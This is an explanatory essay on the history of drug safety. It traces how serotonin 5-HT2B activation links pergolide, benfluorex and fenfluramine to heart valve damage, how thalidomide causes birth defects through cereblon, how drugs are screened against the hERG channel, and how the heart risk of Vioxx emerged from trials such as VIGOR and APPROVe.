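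Doctors first noticed the damage in their patients. *Valvular heart disease in patients taking pergolide* (2002) describes three patients with badly leaking valves who were examined at the Mayo Clinic between September 2000 and April 2002. All three were taking pergolide, and none had taken fenfluramine or the migraine drugs. Heidi Connolly, Hartzell Schaff and William Edwards, who co-wrote the paper, had all worked on the fen-phen cases and knew what such valves looked like.

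By 2002, another group had measured the effect of pergolide and a similar drug, cabergoline, on 5-HT2B. Hutcheson and colleagues report that this group was comparing Parkinson's drugs and thought the effect might be part of the benefit. The measurement was correct, but only someone thinking about heart valves would have seen it as a warning.

In The Microdose's interview *Heart risks, serotonin, and fen-phen*, Bryan Roth, whose laboratory worked on both the 2000 and 2003 studies, says that he notified the FDA and drug companies about several Parkinson's and migraine drugs and that they ignored his recommendations. This is not quite fair to the FDA in the case of pergolide. Patient Care's *pergolide permax withdrawn over heart valvulopathies* reports that the agency knew of the link to heart valve disease in 2002 and that the drug's label carried a warning from 2003. Pergolide still stayed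 on sale in the United States until 2007.

Two controlled studies published that January made the case much stronger. *Valvular heart disease and the use of dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease* (2007) compared heart scans of 155 patients and 90 controls, and found moderate or severe valve leaks in 23.4% of patients on pergolide, 28.6% of those on cabergoline and 5.6% of controls. None of the 42 patients on newer drugs of the same class had one. The other study, summarised by NEJM Clinician, used the records of 11,417 British patients. Newly diagnosed leaks were about seven times as common with pergolide, and five times as common with cabergoline, as with neither drug.

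The comparison with other Parkinson's drugs also tested the mechanism. Lisuride, bromocriptine and terguride act strongly on 5-HT2A but activate 5-HT2B little or not at all. By 2011, according to Hutcheson and colleagues, nobody had linked any of the three to valve disease.

A US government programme then screened 2,200 drugs and similar compounds and found 27 that activate 5-HT2B. Seven were already known to damage valves, and six were approved medicines that nobody had suspected. Hutcheson and colleagues were most concerned about two drugs that people take for years: quinidine, for irregular heartbeat, and guanfacine, for high blood pressure and for attention deficit disorder in children. They worried less about two nasal decongestants, which people normally use for a few days. A positive result is a reason to examine patients, but does not show that ordinary doses have harmed anyone.

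In the 2003 study, researchers found that MDMA (ecstasy) made human valve cells multiply in the laboratory, and predicted from this that long-term users could develop valve disease. Researchers now have the same worry about people who regularly take small doses of psychedelics. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* judges this risk plausible but not demonstrated. One large analysis of health data found slightly more valve disease among people who had ever used hallucinogens, but the data did not include dose or frequency of use. Settling the question would require heart scans of regular users.

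### Why benfluorex stayed on sale

Patients in France remained exposed to benfluorex after researchers had identified the mechanism. Servier had sold the drug since 1976, and researchers had described it as a fenfluramine derivative as early as 1970. The body turns both drugs into norfenfluramine, so by the end of 2000 a pharmacologist who knew these facts could have predicted that benfluorex would damage heart valves. About 300,000 people a year in France were still taking it when Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010) began the investigation reported in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*.

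One reason was that Servier sold benfluorex for overweight diabetics and people with high blood fats, while the fenfluramines that regulators had withdrawn were sold as appetite suppressants. France's social affairs inspectorate concluded in January 2011 that the company had obscured benfluorex's relationship to fenfluramine, and that regulators could have withdrawn benfluorex as early as 1999. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the French drug agency for acting too slowly.

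There was also little direct evidence from patients. Doctors published one case of valve disease in a benfluorex user in 2003 and another in 2006. With several hundred thousand people taking the drug, two cases could easily have looked like coincidence to anyone who did not consider what the body converts it into.

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, and her colleagues designed their study to separate the drug's effect from the many other causes of leaking valves. They reviewed the files of 682 patients admitted to their hospital with a leaking mitral valve and found an explanation, such as rheumatic fever or a torn valve cord, for 636. They could not classify 19 because information was missing, and the remaining 27 had no known cause. The researchers matched each of these 27 with two patients of the same sex and similar age whose leaks had an explanation. Nurses who did not know which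 group a patient belonged to then asked the patients and their doctors which drugs the patients had taken.

Of the 27 patients with unexplained leaks, 19 had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54 controls. The three controls who took the drug had all started it after their leaks were diagnosed. The odds ratio was (19/8) ÷ (3/51) = 40. It fell to 17 after adjustment for weight, diabetes and past use of dexfenfluramine, with a confidence interval of 3.5 to 83. Even a large error in the adjustment would probably not remove an association this strong.

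*Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* (Derumeaux, Ernande and colleagues, 2012) reports Servier's own randomised trial, which compared a year of benfluorex with a year of pioglitazone, another diabetes drug, in 846 patients. The trial's main purpose was to compare the drugs' effects on blood sugar. The investigators added heart scans when they planned it in 2005, because of the first case report and because they knew that the body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine. Investigators in the earlier fenfluramine trials had no such reason to scan.

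Among 615 patients with usable scans from before and after treatment, valve leaks appeared or worsened in 27% of those on benfluorex and 11% of those on pioglitazone. Nearly all the new leaks were minor, and none was moderate or severe. The comparison group was essential because 84% of the patients had some valve abnormality before they took either drug.

France withdrew benfluorex on 26 November 2009. Frachon and colleagues credit their study, which was published the following April, while Derumeaux and colleagues say that regulators also had early results from the trial. Both were good studies, but they confirmed what researchers could have inferred nine years earlier. In the meantime, regulators had in effect waited for proof that the drug was harmful, although its breakdown product was already known to be.

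### Lorcaserin and the return of fenfluramine

Chemists also used the mechanism to design a safer diet pill. Norfenfluramine suppresses appetite partly by activating 5-HT2C in the brain, so a drug that activated 5-HT2C but not 5-HT2B might help people lose weight without harming their valves. The two receptors are similar, which makes such a drug difficult to design, but lorcaserin, which the FDA approved in 2012, came close. *Cardiovascular Risks and Benefits of Medications Used for Weight Loss* (Bramante, Raatz and colleagues, 2020) reports that lorcaserin binds over 100 times more tightly to 5-HT2C than to 5-HT2B and was not associated with valve disease. It also describes a three-year placebo-controlled trial in which lorcaserin did not increase heart attacks or strokes.

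Their review appeared in January 2020. The next month the FDA asked the manufacturer, Eisai, to withdraw lorcaserin because of cancer. In the same trial, which had about 12,000 patients, 7.7% of those on lorcaserin developed cancer compared with 7.1% of those on placebo. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six, so the result suggested a risk but did not prove one. But the FDA saw no benefit that justified the risk. It had rejected lorcaserin in 2010 partly because the drug caused tumours in rats. Lorcaserin was apparently safe for heart valves, as its designers had intended, but avoiding 5-HT2B could not protect patients from unrelated harms such as cancer.

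Fenfluramine returned in 2020 as an epilepsy treatment, when American, European and British regulators approved it for seizures in Dravet syndrome, a rare and severe form that begins in infancy. In 2022 the FDA added Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, another severe childhood epilepsy. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* (Zhong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditions of use. The American label carries the FDA's most prominent kind of warning, about valve disease and pulmonary hypertension. Patients take lower doses than dieters did, and they must have a heart scan before treatment, every six months during it and once more three to six months after it ends.

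This is reasonable because the balance of benefit and risk has changed. Many of these children still have seizures on several other drugs, and the seizures can kill them. Doctors also now know what to look for, and can stop treatment before a mild leak becomes serious. None of the several hundred patients followed for up to three years in the epilepsy trials developed valve disease, which by the rule of three is compatible with a risk of up to about 1%.

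Fenfluramine was still on sale for both conditions in September 2025. Zhong and colleagues analysed spontaneous reports that the FDA had received about 2,612 patients by the end of 2024, and found strong signals for leaking valves. These signals are difficult to interpret because doctors scan every fenfluramine patient twice a year, so they will find and report slight leaks that they would not notice in patients on other drugs. Reports also doubled between 2023 and 2024, which may reflect growing use as much as growing harm.

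### How thalidomide causes birth defects

It took almost 50 years to find the protein through which thalidomide harms the embryo. In 2010 a group led by Hiroshi Handa in Tokyo attached the drug to magnetic beads and mixed them with an extract of human cells. When they pulled the beads out, a protein called cereblon came with them. The group then gave thalidomide to zebrafish embryos, and their fins developed abnormally. Embryos with an altered form of cereblon that thalidomide could not bind were largely protected.

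Cereblon is part of a group of proteins that marks other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide fits into a pocket on cereblon's surface and changes its shape slightly, so that it attaches to proteins it doesn't normally bind, and the cell breaks them down. In 2018, a group at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and another at the drug company Celgene found that one of these proteins is SALL4, which controls genes while the limbs and organs are forming. People born with only one working copy of the SALL4 gene can have missing thumbs, shortened arms and defects of the ears, eyes and heart. These defects are so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors had mistaken some of these people for thalidomide victims.

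This also explains why mice do not develop the typical limb defects. Mouse cereblon differs from the human protein by one amino acid at a critical position, so thalidomide affects it much less. Mouse SALL4 is different too, and does not break down even when researchers supply human cereblon. Grünenthal could therefore have tested thousands of pregnant mice without seeing the limb defects. The Boston group found that thalidomide causes SALL4 to break down in humans, other primates and rabbits, but not in rodents or fish. That fits the animal tests of the 1960s, in which rabbits and monkeys predicted the harm to humans better than rats did.

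SALL4 is probably not the only protein involved. Thalidomide damages zebrafish fins even though it does not destroy their SALL4, and it kills some rat embryos. In 2019 Handa's group and others proposed that the loss of another protein, p63, causes some of the damage.

Thalidomide and two close relatives, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, are now important treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Here too they work through cereblon, causing the breakdown of two proteins that myeloma cells need to survive. The birth defects arise in the same way, but from the loss of different proteins. Companies developing new drugs that act on cereblon can test whether candidates also break down SALL4 and favour those that don't. They can also avoid relying on tests in mice and rats. Nobody can yet be sure that a drug that spares SALL4 is safe in pregnancy. The programmes for thalidomide and its two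 relatives still require pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant.

### Heart rhythm and the hERG channel

Screening for a known mechanism has worked best at preventing a dangerous heart rhythm. After each heartbeat, potassium flows out of the heart's muscle cells and resets them electrically for the next one. Much of it passes through a protein called the hERG channel. If a drug blocks this channel, the cells take longer to reset, which shows on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval. Occasionally the delay sets off torsades de pointes, a very fast rhythm that can cause fainting or sudden death.

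Here too, patients were harmed before anyone understood why. Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, went on sale in the United States in 1985. The liver normally breaks it down so fast that little reaches the heart, but in 1990 doctors described a woman who developed torsades while taking it with ketoconazole, an antifungal that slows this breakdown. Researchers linked hERG to an inherited form of the same rhythm disturbance in 1995, and soon showed that terfenadine blocks the channel. Around a dozen drugs, including the antipsychotic sertindole, left the market or faced severe restrictions because of this problem.

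Companies now test candidate drugs on cells that contain the hERG channel. They measure the concentration that blocks half the current and compare it with the concentration expected in patients' blood. Many look for a blocking concentration at least thirty times higher than the one expected in blood. Under international standards adopted in 2005, companies also carefully measure how most new drugs affect the QT interval in people. An average increase of around 5 milliseconds is enough to concern regulators.

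Measuring the QT interval can reveal a risk of torsades without the huge trial needed to detect torsades itself. If torsades affected 1 user in 50,000, a trial would need 150,000 patients with no cases to rule out that rate. But a drug that blocks hERG lengthens the QT interval in most people who take enough of it. Suppose it adds 10 milliseconds on average, and the change varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. With 50 healthy volunteers, the standard error of the average is 10/√50, or about 1.4 milliseconds, so investigators would be very unlikely to miss the effect. They can learn of the danger without any volunteer developing torsades.

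No drug developed under the 2005 standards is known to have been withdrawn for unexpectedly causing torsades. But the standards have probably led companies to abandon some safe drugs. Verapamil, a long-established heart drug, blocks hERG but rarely if ever causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel, which offsets the effect. A company that discovered verapamil today might drop it after the first test. Regulators have since revised their guidance to give more weight to combined evidence from several tests.

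### What a screening panel can miss

Companies now run the hERG and 5-HT2B tests as part of wider safety panels, which check a candidate drug against dozens of proteins linked to known adverse reactions. In 2012 scientists from AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer published a recommended minimum list of 44 proteins. Companies first test the drug at a single high concentration, then measure more precisely wherever it has an effect, much as Rothman and colleagues did. The tests are cheap enough to run before a company has chosen which compound to develop, when changing the molecule is still easy.

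Roth told The Microdose that when a drug in development activates 5-HT2B, companies "throw it away". This is probably true of most drugs for long-term use, though the approval of fenfluramine for epilepsy shows that regulators will accept the risk if the disease is serious enough. Nobody can count the patients these decisions have protected, because the abandoned drugs never reached them.

A panel of 44 proteins covers about 0.2% of the roughly 20,000 encoded by human genes. The 2012 list did not include cereblon, although Handa's group had identified it two years earlier as the protein through which thalidomide causes birth defects. A company could therefore have run every recommended test on thalidomide without testing that protein. Many type B reactions also depend on a patient's immune system, which a binding test does not reproduce. Testing only the drug itself can also miss a danger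 that comes mainly from a breakdown product such as norfenfluramine.

Companies can add a protein to the panel only after someone has connected it with a harm. Researchers learned that 5-HT2B and hERG belonged there after patients taking fenfluramine and terfenadine fell ill. Companies can now detect the danger of a drug that acts on either protein before anyone takes it. A drug that causes harm through a protein not on the panel can still pass every test.

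## Vioxx: a predicted heart risk and the trials that showed it, 1996 to 2004

Doctors saw the harm from thalidomide and fen-phen before anyone could explain it, but with Vioxx the explanation came first. By 1997 some scientists at Merck, the American company developing the drug, had a specific biological reason to fear that it might cause heart attacks. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 as a painkiller, mainly for arthritis, and about 80 million people took it. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

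### How a painkiller could cause a clot

Merck wanted rofecoxib, sold under the brand name Vioxx, to replace NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs) such as ibuprofen and naproxen, which relieve pain but can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. NSAIDs block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme that starts turning a fatty acid from cell membranes into chemical messengers that vary by tissue. In an inflamed joint the main product is a prostaglandin that causes pain, and in the stomach it is one that protects the lining. Platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to form clots, make thromboxane, which encourages clumping and narrows arteries. The lining of blood vessels makes prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects.

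Around 1990 biologists discovered that the enzyme has two forms. COX-1 is present in most tissues, including the stomach and platelets, while COX-2 appears mainly where there is inflammation. COX-2 has a side pocket that COX-1 lacks, so chemists could make bulky molecules that fit only COX-2. Such a drug, called a COX-2 inhibitor, ought to relieve pain without harming the stomach.

The same selectivity could also make clots more likely. Grosser, Fries and FitzGerald (2006), in *Biological basis for the cardiovascular consequences of COX-2 inhibition*, set out the reasoning:

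1. The prostacyclin in blood vessels comes mainly from COX-2, so the drug reduces it.
2. Mature platelets contain no COX-2, so they go on making thromboxane.
3. With less prostacyclin to restrain them, platelets clump more readily when something provokes them, such as a fatty deposit that ruptures in an artery of the heart.
4. The clot blocks the artery and causes a heart attack, or a stroke if the artery supplies the brain.

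Older NSAIDs reduce thromboxane as well as prostacyclin, which may offset some of the danger. The hypothesis is named after Garret FitzGerald, who led much of the research behind it, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But he made a specific prediction before the trials. The harm would follow from the drug's intended action (a type A reaction), and every COX-2 inhibitor should share it.

### The urine studies

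Step 1 surprised researchers. They had assumed that a COX-2 inhibitor would not affect prostacyclin, because cells from the lining of blood vessels contain only COX-1 when they grow in a still dish. They could check this in people by measuring prostacyclin's breakdown products in urine. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes a study that Merck sponsored in 1996 and 1997, in which rofecoxib cut these products by about half in healthy volunteers. In early 1999, FitzGerald's group published a similar result for celecoxib, a rival drug (McAdam and colleagues, 1999). Neither drug reduced thromboxane.

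The group also suggested why people had drawn the wrong conclusion from cells in a dish. Flowing blood drags on the cells lining a vessel, and laboratory experiments had shown that this drag makes them produce COX-2.

Merck's staff tried to tone down the rofecoxib paper before publication. Krumholz and colleagues quote internal e-mails in which officials objected to the academic authors' suggestion that blocking COX-2 in vessel walls might promote clots. The authors agreed to changes. Their draft had stated that rofecoxib decreased the body's production of prostacyclin. The revised sentence left out the drug's effect and stated only that COX-2 "may play a role" in that production. Krumholz and his co-authors saw these documents while working for people who were suing Merck, but the change in wording is documented.

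Nobody followed up the urine results with a trial of heart risk. According to Krumholz and colleagues, Merck's application to the FDA contained nine studies, none of them designed to assess that risk. The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the agency's medical reviewers pointed to a need for more studies, but that the data contained too few heart problems for them to reach a meaningful conclusion.

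Trials of a painkiller are bound to be poor at detecting rare harms such as clots. Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist, told the US Senate that a few hundred patients followed for six weeks are enough to show pain relief. Three hundred patients taking a drug for six weeks accumulate about 35 patient-years of treatment (a patient-year is one person treated for one year). At the rate of clots later seen in rofecoxib users, investigators would expect about one case in every two trials of that size.

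### VIGOR

The first large trial was VIGOR, which Merck began in 1999. *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), Merck's briefing document for the FDA, states that the trial was meant to prove that rofecoxib was safer for the stomach than an older NSAID, so that Merck could change the label. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the recommended maximum for long-term use, and followed them for a median of nine months. Patients could not take aspirin, which might have hidden differences between the two drugs in both stomach bleeding and clots.

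Rofecoxib cut serious stomach problems by about half, but 20 of the 4,047 patients on it had heart attacks, compared with 4 of the 4,029 on naproxen. If the two drugs carried the same risk, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen about once in 650 trials. Karha and Topol (2004) report in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that the FDA examined the raw data for a wider range of cardiovascular events and found that the two groups had begun to diverge within 30 days.

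Some sources give the rate of heart attacks on rofecoxib as 0.4% and others as 0.5%, because the November 2000 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine* left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Among 4,047 patients, 17 cases is 0.42% and 20 is 0.49%. The omission made little difference to the statistics, since a split as uneven as 17 to 4 would still happen by chance only about once in 140 trials.

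The missing heart data did more damage to trust. In December 2005 the journal published an "expression of concern", a formal warning to readers about an article's reliability. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that the editors thought the omission called the study's integrity into question and asked for a correction. Merck and the investigators who did not work for it stood by the results. The journal repeated its concern in March 2006. According to a news report reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen, the journal had found that data were deleted from the manuscript on a Merck computer shortly before submission.

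The authors argued that the three heart attacks fell outside the analysis they had planned in advance. Such plans keep investigators from getting the result they want by choosing when to stop counting. But a plan doesn't prevent authors from mentioning extra cases separately, and they had time to do so. An editor at a competing journal, *JAMA*, made the same point.

### The naproxen explanation

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. The published article presented the result as a reduction in heart attacks among patients on naproxen and did not discuss whether rofecoxib had raised the risk.

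This explanation also had a plausible mechanism. Naproxen blocks COX-1 in platelets, as aspirin does, and in some people the effect lasts from one dose to the next. Doctors already knew that aspirin prevents heart attacks by reducing thromboxane. Merck could therefore answer one biological argument with another, but no one could tell from the mechanisms alone how large each effect was.

The size of the difference was the best evidence against explaining it by naproxen's protective effect alone. The table compares the ratios expected under different explanations if naproxen prevents 30% of heart attacks, which is roughly what aspirin does. For rofecoxib's effect, it uses the approximate doubling of risk found in a later trial.

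| Explanation | Heart attacks on rofecoxib for each one on naproxen |
|---|---|
| Naproxen prevents 30%, rofecoxib has no effect | 1.4 |
| Rofecoxib doubles the risk, naproxen has no effect | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.9 |
| **Seen in VIGOR** | **5.0 (95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 15)** |

Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to produce the result by itself. If it prevented them only as well as aspirin does, the chance of a split as lopsided as 20 heart attacks to 4 would have been about 1%. Grosser and colleagues judge that the result fits a combination of harm from rofecoxib and some protection from naproxen. That is the most sensible reading, and researchers could have reached it in 2000.

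In August 2001 Mukherjee (2001) and two fellow cardiologists in Cleveland reviewed the trials in *JAMA* and drew attention to the prostacyclin hypothesis. To make up for the missing placebo group, they compared patients on rofecoxib with people who had taken placebo in four older aspirin trials. The heart attack rate was 0.74% a year on rofecoxib and 0.52% on placebo. Grosser and colleagues point out that this was weak evidence, because two of the four placebo groups had higher rates than the patients on rofecoxib. The cardiologists also called for a trial designed to measure heart risk, which was sounder than their comparison.

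### APPROVe

No such trial took place. The answer came from APPROVe, Merck's trial of whether rofecoxib could stop bowel polyps from growing back. Drazen (2005), in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, criticises the manufacturers for responding to the first signs of heart risk with trials of new uses for their drugs. This is a little unfair in the case of APPROVe, which began enrolling patients in February 2000, before the VIGOR results were out. But he is right that Merck could have started a heart trial at any time afterwards.

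*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports the heart results of a trial at 108 centres in 29 countries. The 2,586 patients had each had at least one polyp removed, and they took either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or an identical placebo for up to three years. Because these patients did not need a painkiller, the investigators could use a placebo for far longer than they could have in patients with arthritis. Outside committees that did not know who was taking the drug decided which suspected clots were genuine.

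| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed clot-related event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Patients with a stroke caused by a clot | 11 | 6 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The risk was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. On the advice of the trial's safety board and steering committee, Merck stopped the trial about two months early and withdrew the drug the same day.

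The trial excluded only patients with recent or severe cardiovascular problems, and Bresalier and colleagues report that 8% to 9% of those enrolled had a history of cardiovascular disease. Karha and Topol mistakenly write that the trial excluded anyone with such a history, which would have made the result even more alarming.

The difference between the groups was 16 extra patients with an event per 1,000 over about two and a half years. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies this rate by 80 million users and suggests that rofecoxib might have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That is almost certainly too high, because many people took the drug for much less than two and a half years. If the average user took it for three months, the same calculation would give about 140,000. Nobody knows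 the true average, but even the lower figure would make rofecoxib one of the most harmful drugs ever sold.

### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

When Merck announced that it was withdrawing rofecoxib, it described a risk in patients who had taken the drug for more than 18 months. Anyone who had taken it for less time could conclude that it had not harmed them. The 18-month threshold also mattered in court, because many of the people suing had taken the drug for less time than that.

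The APPROVe results seem to support it at first.

| | Rofecoxib: events (per 100 patient-years) | Placebo: events (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

But the relative risk rose mainly because the placebo group's rate fell by two-thirds, while the rate on rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. Taking a placebo for 18 months should not prevent clots, so the fall was probably due largely to chance. If we compare each rofecoxib rate with the placebo group's rate over the whole trial, 0.78, the relative risk is 1.7 in the first 18 months and 2.2 afterwards. The confidence interval for the first 18 months also includes 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial. The data are therefore compatible with a risk that was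 present from the start.

The investigators had chosen the 18-month dividing line after seeing the results. Their main evidence that the risk changed over time was a test that gave P = 0.01. In 2006 the journal corrected the paper. Merck's analysts had used time itself in the test instead of the logarithm of time, as planned. The planned test gave P = 0.07. The correction also removed the statements that the risk appeared only after 18 months. VIGOR also suggests that the risk can appear earlier, since its groups separated within weeks, although its patients took twice the dose and had a disease that itself raises the risk of heart attack.

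Other heart problems clearly began early in APPROVe. Rofecoxib raised blood pressure within four weeks. By about five months, more patients on rofecoxib than on placebo were developing heart failure or fluid in the lungs, and by the end of the trial 17 patients on rofecoxib had done so, compared with 4 on placebo.

### Why no doctor could have noticed

Rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of a common illness, and doctors are very poor at noticing that. To see why, consider how much treatment it takes to tell a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years from one of 0.78. Call the two rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and suppose each group has *n* patient-years of follow-up. If cases arise independently, the standard error of the difference between the rates is √((*r*₁ + *r*₂)/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error: 1.96 for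 the usual 5% significance level, plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

With the unrounded rates from APPROVe, this is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.01504 + 0.00782)/(0.00722)² ≈ 3,400

So each group needs about 3,400 patient-years. APPROVe had slightly fewer, which gave it about a 76% chance of detecting a difference this large.

A doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would see one or two heart attacks, strokes or other clots a year, compared with slightly fewer than one if the same patients weren't taking the drug. The doctor would need 34 years to accumulate 3,400 patient-years, and would still need an equal number of similar patients not taking the drug for comparison.

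Spontaneous reports were unlikely to make up for this because they depend on doctors noticing something unusual. Drazen points out that an increase in a common illness such as heart attack does far more damage to public health than the rare reactions these reports detect well.

Mukherjee reports that American doctors wrote more than 100 million prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib in the year to July 2000. If each prescription lasted a month, patients accumulated 3,400 patient-years of use about every four hours. Some researchers looked for the harm in patient records, with mixed results.

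A trial designed to measure heart risk could have been quite small. If patients with heart disease had four times the rate of clots and rofecoxib doubled that rate, investigators would have needed only a quarter as much follow-up, or about 860 patient-years in each group. Karha and Topol wanted a trial in such patients, many of whom also had arthritis and were already taking the drug. By 2006 Grosser and colleagues considered such a trial ethically questionable because the danger was well established. It would have been much easier to justify in 2000 or 2001, when Merck maintained that there was no danger.

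### When was the harm provable?

A second way to get enough patients is to combine trials that are each too small, as Merck did in 2001. According to Bresalier and colleagues, its analysis covered 23 trials and more than 28,000 patients and found no significant increase in cardiovascular risk compared with placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen. Merck relied heavily on this result. After the withdrawal, it told a Senate committee that before APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference between rofecoxib and placebo in confirmed heart events (Medical Xpress, 2009).

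Independent researchers led from the University of Berne disagreed. In November 2004 they pooled 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain and counted only heart attacks. There were 52 on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo or other painkillers, for a relative risk of 2.24. The data available by the end of 2000 already gave a relative risk of 2.30, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33, and the group concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

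Their data do not quite prove this. VIGOR supplied 24 of the 64 heart attacks, and the trials before it had recorded only 16, with no sign of a difference. In the comparisons with placebo alone, the relative risk was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, which is consistent with either no harm or a tripling of the risk. The trials alone therefore could not rule out the naproxen explanation. The group tested that explanation separately by pooling 11 studies of naproxen users. The results suggested that naproxen prevents about 14% of heart attacks, far too small an effect to explain VIGOR's result. Merck-funded studies tended to find more protection than the others.

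Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* describes their 2009 analysis of 30 trials with 20,152 participants, which used data Merck had to hand over in litigation. They counted both clots and deaths from any cause and worked out what an analyst would have found at each date.

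| Data available by | Relative risk of a clot or death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The result reached the usual threshold for significance in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. But repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Testing a harmless drug four times as data accumulate gives about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 5% for a single test. All the authors had also worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck. The evidence from 2002 is harder to dismiss because the estimate had barely changed while the confidence interval had narrowed.

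Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Merck's 2001 analysis combined heart attacks with strokes and some other deaths. In the Berne group's trials, strokes were about equally common with and without rofecoxib, so including them would have diluted a real increase in heart attacks. The Berne group suggested that Merck's inclusion of events that no independent committee had checked may also have contributed. In the group's own data, rofecoxib users had 3.9 times the risk of a heart attack in trials with outside review and no clear increase in trials without it, though VIGOR was one of the reviewed trials and supplied many of the cases. In APPROVe, such checking made almost no difference. The relative risk was 1.90 for clots reported by investigators (77 patients on rofecoxib and 44 on placebo) and 1.92 for confirmed events.

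By the end of 2000, researchers had predicted a heart risk on biological grounds, a large trial had appeared to show it, and an alternative explanation could account for only part of the trial's result. This strong signal was more than enough to justify a heart trial and a prominent warning, though it did not prove that ordinary doses were harmful.

### How Merck and the FDA responded

Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, and the agency's arthritis advisers met to discuss them in February 2001. The label did not change until April 2002. The new label carried a cardiovascular precaution, but it could easily be read as reassurance because the label also included two placebo-controlled studies that had found no difference in clots between Vioxx and placebo. Merck drew attention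 to those studies, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002).

Merck had less reassuring figures from trials in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001 its own analysts found that 34 patients on rofecoxib had died in two of these trials, compared with 12 on placebo, with a little over 1,000 patients in each group. In the update it sent to the FDA that July, Merck counted deaths differently and reported 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. The deaths were an urgent reason to investigate, but they did not clearly confirm the clotting hypothesis, because earlier pooled analyses that included Alzheimer's trials had not found more cardiovascular events on rofecoxib.

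Merck was meanwhile spending around $100 million a year advertising the drug directly to the American public. When other researchers reported a higher risk in patient records, the company replied that such studies were flawed and that only a randomised trial could settle the question. This was a reasonable view of the evidence, but Merck did not run that trial, although it was the organisation best able to do so.

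Merck rejects this account of its behaviour. In a letter from the company, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) calls any suggestion that Merck acted improperly in developing or marketing the drug "simply false" and describes its marketing as balanced and accurate. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) reports that Merck faced more than 27,000 lawsuits and agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle them, without admitting fault.

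Critics ask why the FDA never made Merck run a heart trial. Berman (2021) argues that *The New England Journal of Medicine* and an FDA advisory committee missed chances to force further studies. The FDA had less power than this suggests, because it had no clear authority to order safety trials of drugs already on sale until Congress granted it in 2007. But it could have pressed for a stronger warning much sooner, and its own reviewers had identified the gap in the evidence before approval.

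### Was the prediction right for the right reason?

Three COX-2 inhibitors with different chemical structures, rofecoxib, celecoxib and valdecoxib, have raised the risk of heart attack and stroke in placebo-controlled trials. Celecoxib more than doubled the risk of serious cardiovascular events in another polyp trial, and the risk was greater at the higher dose. Valdecoxib roughly tripled the risk of heart attack and stroke in patients who took it, along with an injected form, for 10 to 14 days after heart bypass surgery. The cause is very probably the action the drugs share, blocking COX-2, since an off-target effect peculiar to one molecule would not explain the harm from all three.

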